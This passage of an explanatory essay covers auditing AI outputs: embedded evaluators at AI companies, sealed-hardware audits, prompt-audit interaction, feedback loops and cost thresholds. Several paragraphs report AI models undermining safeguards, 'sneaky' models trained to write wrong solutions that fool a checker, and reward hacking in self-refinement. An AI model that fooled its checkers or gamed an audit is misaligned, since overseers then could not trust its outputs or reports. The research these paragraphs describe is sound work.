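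Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator in Accenture's position could lose a partnership as well as a fee.

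The companies and the evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

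Anthropic's terms now vary with the level of access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish the results, while evaluators at the next level can publish without it. METR, the only evaluator at the highest level, publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

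OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

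These evaluators do examine some outputs. One of Apollo's questions is whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine the company's safeguards during internal use, and answering it involves examining records of what the models did. But the evaluators are looking for dangerous behaviour, and the agreements don't include checking whether customers get correct answers. Anyone who wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong about vaccines still has to rely on academics, journalists and fact-checkers.

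### An open model in sealed hardware

Companies justify much of their control over audits by saying they need to protect trade secrets and customers' data. Under one proposal, a language model would read the confidential records so that no person at the auditing organisation has to see them. The model's weights would be public, and it would run on trusted hardware that signs a record of the computation.

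The company and the auditor agree on a plan that specifies the data, the prompts and code, and the results to release. Both sign it and send their encrypted data to the hardware. The hardware runs the plan and releases only the agreed results, which might be a single yes or no.

For example, a chatbot company could submit 10,000 health answers along with the pages its model retrieved. The auditor could supply a prompt for checking whether each page supports the claim. If the plan allows the auditor to see only the share of unsupported claims, nobody's medical questions are revealed to the auditor. After signing the plan, the company can't change the prompt or withhold a bad result from the auditor.

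Neither party has to trust the other to handle its data honestly, but both have to trust the hardware. Its manufacturer could make mistakes, and researchers know of attacks that extract information from some chips of this kind. The existing prototype is a demonstration and isn't yet secure, because anyone can sign in as either party and see the data.

Both sides also have to trust the model's judgment. The signed record can show that a particular model read the answers, but not that its verdicts were right. Because the model is public, a dishonest company could test different wordings on its own copy until it found one that made the model approve bad answers. The designers suggest choosing among several models at random when the audit runs, so the wording would have to fool all of them. This may help less than it seems, since different models often make the same mistakes.

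A company that thinks the model flagged something wrongly could appeal by submitting more context, which the hardware would assess under an agreed prompt. In the designers' example, the model flags what looks like a public figure's name but is the name of an internal product. The designers argue that such appeals would make false alarms easy enough to correct that the model could flag items readily. But the company has no reason to appeal when the model misses an error, so the auditor would still need to measure the detection rate.

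If a company and its auditor agree on the audit plan in advance, any dispute over publication happens earlier, while they negotiate the plan. A company with more bargaining power could refuse an awkward question or agree to release only a vague result.

The hardware also can't detect whether the company submitted everything. If the company leaves out its worst answers, the signed result will be an accurate summary of a misleading sample. The designers would have a human evaluator with access to the company's systems return periodically to check that the right data still reach the hardware. That evaluator could face the same pressures over appointment, pay and access as any other auditor.

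## How prompting and auditing work together

Anyone who wants accurate outputs can write a better prompt and then audit the output. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 claims, and 100 of them are wrong. A better prompt would reduce that to 60. An auditor detects 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and someone deletes every flagged claim.

| | Errors before the audit | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Errors left | Precision |
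|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt only | 60 | – | – | 60 | – |
| Audit only | 100 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 57% |
| Both | 60 | 36 | 47 | 24 | 43% |
| Both, if detection drops to 40% | 60 | 24 | 47 | 36 | 34% |

The prompt removes 40% of the errors and the audit removes 60% of the rest, so 24 of every 100 original errors remain. The auditor's precision falls because the prompt has made errors rarer, even though the auditor is as good as before at telling errors from correct outputs.

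The last row covers the case where the errors that remain after prompting are harder to find than the original ones. A better prompt may mostly prevent obvious errors, such as invented references, and leave the subtle ones. If the audit catches 40% of the remaining errors, the two methods together leave 36, only 4 fewer than the audit alone. If it catches less than a third, they leave more than the audit alone.

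Auditors can catch far fewer errors when the generator improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. On one set of 181 maths problems, filtering the answers with GPT-4o narrowed the performance gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

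Zhou and colleagues compared different models, which probably differ far more than one model does under two prompts. Still, an operator who improves a prompt should remeasure the auditor's detection rate.

### Prompts that make an output easier to check

A prompt can also raise the detection rate. The vaccine reader could ask for one claim per line, each with the paper's identifier, an exact quotation and the numbers behind any percentage. A program could then look up the identifier and search for the quotation, and anyone could recompute the efficacy from the numbers given. The auditor also wouldn't have to split a paragraph into claims, provided each line makes sense on its own.

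Some aids for checking an answer mostly persuade people to accept it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those who saw the whole article, and were about as accurate. People who saw a model's explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

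Highlighting has a similar drawback. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and mark them again where the answer used them. People checked answers faster, in about 47 seconds instead of 62, and got better at recognising correct ones, but they also accepted more wrong ones. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), 60 people checked summaries with and without links from the numbers to the source data. With the links, they found the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident, but neither figure measures whether they caught more errors.

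Readers may also ignore references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Asking a model for quotations and identifiers is therefore most useful when a program or an appointed auditor will check them all.

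Making text easier to check can make its errors harder to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and "sneaky" models to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. As training went on, people under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

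Telling a model that the auditor will flag every claim without a quotation may lead it to attach a genuine quotation that supports only half of a claim, or to leave out a true claim that is hard to source. The audit therefore has to check for omissions too.

Asking for checkable text can also lower accuracy, a loss some researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. Users can try something similar by asking for an answer in one prompt and a list of claims with quotations in the next. The models that lost accuracy to formatting in the test by Lee and colleagues recovered most of it this way. Someone then has to check that the list matches the original answer.

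### Sending the findings back to the generator

The auditor can also send the claims it flags back to the generator for revision. In the example with both methods, the auditor flags 36 errors and 47 correct claims. If the generator fixes 27 of the errors (75%) but introduces errors into more than 27 of the correct claims, the revision adds more errors than it removes.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. The responses met 84% of 1,664 requirements at first. The model that wrote each response then revised it once, with one of several kinds of feedback:

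| Feedback | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the model revised its responses using feedback from the judge that saw only the response, it met 90 requirements it had previously missed and broke 331 it had previously met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

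Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge that saw the user's request but not the requirements, and its feedback still lowered the result by 8 points. This setup may be more realistic than one where the judge never sees the task, since a company could easily recreate it by putting its requirements in a system prompt that the auditor doesn't see.

Feedback from a judge did not reliably help, even when the judge had the right material. Its one-point lead over a bare instruction to revise is too small to count as an improvement. On maths problems, the bare instruction lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%. Feedback from a Gemini judge that saw the problem lowered accuracy only slightly, to 86%, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by nearly 6 points.

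Kumar and colleagues think the precision of the judge's reports explains these results. The explanation fits, but they arrived at it after their first prediction about the order of the results had failed, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance. They also found a simple way to make reports more precise. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

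Even if revision improves the output, the same audit can no longer measure the improvement. A generator that revises until the auditor flags nothing will pass the audit whether 2 errors remain or 20. Correcting for the auditor's known error rates doesn't help, because those rates came from ordinary outputs and don't apply to outputs revised until they passed. With no flags, the correction formula for model auditors would put the true error rate at about −9%, which is impossible.

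### Keeping one check out of the loop

One remedy is a held-out check, whose findings never reach the generator or the person who edits its prompt. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence for this. In its experiment, GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second instance of GPT-3.5 acted as judge, giving feedback and scores. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores fell in the last round. A third instance saw each essay on its own and gave no feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

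The gap between the judge and the human raters also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5. These are old models and essay quality is subjective, but the result suggests that even the same model can serve as a held-out check if it is kept out of the conversation.

The pressure is stronger when developers train a model on a checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one, faulty software tests inflated the training score but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests. In another, occasionally using a trusted check delayed the damage from a faulty checker but did not fix the problem. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. An operator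 who repeatedly revises a prompt in response to an audit could do the same before the first revision and after the last.

Rotating auditors is another possible remedy, but there is less evidence for it. A new auditor may catch errors that the last one kept passing, though correlated errors limit the benefit. Each new auditor also adds false alarms. If three auditors each wrongly flag 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, together they would wrongly flag about 14%. Rotation may be more useful for the held-out check, because a developer who keeps choosing whichever prompt scores best on that check gradually fits the prompt to it. A fresh sample labelled by people would avoid this but would cost more.

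### Where one company's agent got its reliability

An audit may add little to a system that already has good prompts and tools. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured this for Leni, an AI business analyst made by Dastidar's company. Leni combines general-purpose models with scaffolding (prompts, tools and planning), small models each trained for one job, and verification loops that check and correct the work.

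In the spreadsheet loop, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook and LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula. A specialist with about 4 billion parameters compares the results with the request. If it flags a discrepancy, Opus attempts a repair and the specialist checks again. Dastidar tested Leni on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Base model | Before the loop | Full system |
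|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified (spreadsheet edits) | 400 | 80.25% | 89.75% | 91.25% |
| GAIA validation (long tasks with tools) | 165 | about 60% | about 74% | 75.2% |
| BullshitBench v2 (rejecting invented premises) | 100 | 87% | not measured | 97% |

On the spreadsheets, prompts and scaffolding account for 9.5 of the 11 points gained, and the verification loop accounts for the other 1.5. The loop checked 397 workbooks, 40 of which were wrong. It flagged 8 of the wrong workbooks (20%) and none of the 357 correct ones. It repaired 6 of the 8 it flagged. Dastidar estimates that better detection could add up to 8 points.

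The loop's share is small partly because Dastidar counted the scaffolding first. Scaffolding removed 38 of the base model's 79 failures, which left 41 for the loop. At the same detection and repair rates, a loop without the scaffolding would have repaired about 12 of the 79, for a gain of 3 points. That is twice the reported gain, though far below the 9.5 points from scaffolding.

The loop seems to work better with the specialist as the checker. When the model that had edited the workbooks also did the comparing, repaired workbooks fell from 6 to 2. On the invented premises, a similar swap lowered correct rejections by 4 to 5 points. But Dastidar didn't try a general-purpose model from another company as the checker, so the benefit could come from the specialist's training, its independence or both.

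These results come from a company's evaluation of its own product, and nobody has replicated them. The base score for spreadsheets comes from a public leaderboard where the model had a three-line prompt. The main spreadsheet score comes from a single run, and Dastidar advises treating differences below about 3 points as unresolved. The loop's gain of 1.5 points is below that threshold, but it is more believable than its size suggests because the records list the six workbooks the loop rescued. The first two GAIA figures are internal estimates. GAIA's answers are also public, and the final score would fall to 70.9% if every correct run that encountered a known source of them were counted as a failure.

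### What to do with a flag

The operator can block a flagged claim, ask for a revision, send it to a person or mark it as unresolved. A revision can keep useful information that blocking would lose, but it can also change the draft's intended meaning. In the review of training-free interventions, Huang compares two editing programs, RARR and EFEC, given the same evidence for the same drafts. On one set of factual questions, EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the score by 8 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

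Partial answers are often possible. If a document gives the place of an event but not its date, the operator can keep the place and withhold the date. The operator can also keep an unresolved claim, marked as unresolved, if readers can still use it with caution.

The choice between passing and blocking depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *M* the cost of passing a wrong claim and *F* the cost of blocking a correct one. Passing the claim costs *qM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *q*)*F*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

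$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If *M* is 100 and *F* is 20, the operator should block any claim with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Suppose a person can also check claims without error, and each check counts as a loss of 5. The operator then minimizes the expected loss by passing claims with less than a 5% chance of being wrong, sending those between 5% and 75% to the person, and blocking those above 75%.

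The same costs determine how readily the auditor should flag claims. In the signal-detection model, the best value of the threshold *c* is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-p)F}{pM},$$

where *p* is the share of claims that are wrong. An auditor with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a *d′* of about 1.90. After the better prompt in the example, 60 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and the best thresholds give these results:

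| Cost of a missed error compared with a false alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors left | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 31% | 0.8% | 41 | 8 |
| 5 times as high | 64% | 6% | 22 | 57 |
| 20 times as high | 86% | 21% | 8 | 194 |

The first row might suit a list of film dates, and the last a list of drug doses. A better prompt lowers *p* and so raises the best *c*. If the costs stay the same, the auditor should then flag less readily. Operators may not be able to set the threshold this precisely, because some models hardly respond to instructions to be stricter or more lenient.

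### An experiment to measure the joint effect

None of these studies measured the combined effect of a better prompt and an audit. A factorial experiment could measure it by testing every combination of the two. Kumar and colleagues used this design to study what a judge needs, testing all 16 combinations of four on/off factors on the same 166 answers. For the language-model judge, access to the source accounted for the whole gain in detection, and stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most.

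For prompting and auditing, researchers would give a model the same requests with a plain prompt and a better one, then count the errors in both sets of answers with and without an audit. If *E* is the number of errors left, they could calculate

$$I = \frac{E_{\text{both}}\times E_{\text{neither}}}{E_{\text{prompt}}\times E_{\text{audit}}}.$$

In the invented example, *I* is 24 × 100/(60 × 40), or 1, when detection stays at 60%, and 1.5 when detection drops to 40%. Subtracting error counts would be misleading because, at the same 60% detection rate, the audit removes 60 errors from the original claims but only 36 after the better prompt.

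With 1,000 claims per prompt, the researchers would have about a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant drop in detection from 60% to 40%. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers would probably need several thousand claims per prompt.

They would also need labels that don't come from the auditor under test. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends using different model families to generate and judge the answers, hiding from the judge which condition each answer belongs to, and checking the judge's scores against human labels on a sample. These precautions matter because a prompt can change a judge's score without changing the answer's quality.

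*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student uses an LLM judge to compare two prompts. The judge favours long answers, and one prompt produces shorter text than the other. The student labels 15 answers per prompt without knowing which prompt produced each one. A statistical method then uses those labels to correct the comparison, even though the student doesn't know what the judge's bias is.

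The experiment should also vary how the generator responds to the audit. For each of the two prompts, the researchers could compare no audit, an audit followed by deletion, an audit followed by revision, and an instruction to revise without any findings. The last option is needed because such an instruction improved the responses by itself in the test by Kumar and colleagues. Researchers would have to score all eight combinations with the separate labels, because scoring with the auditor's flags would favour answers revised to remove those flags. They would also have to count the correct claims lost as well as the errors left.
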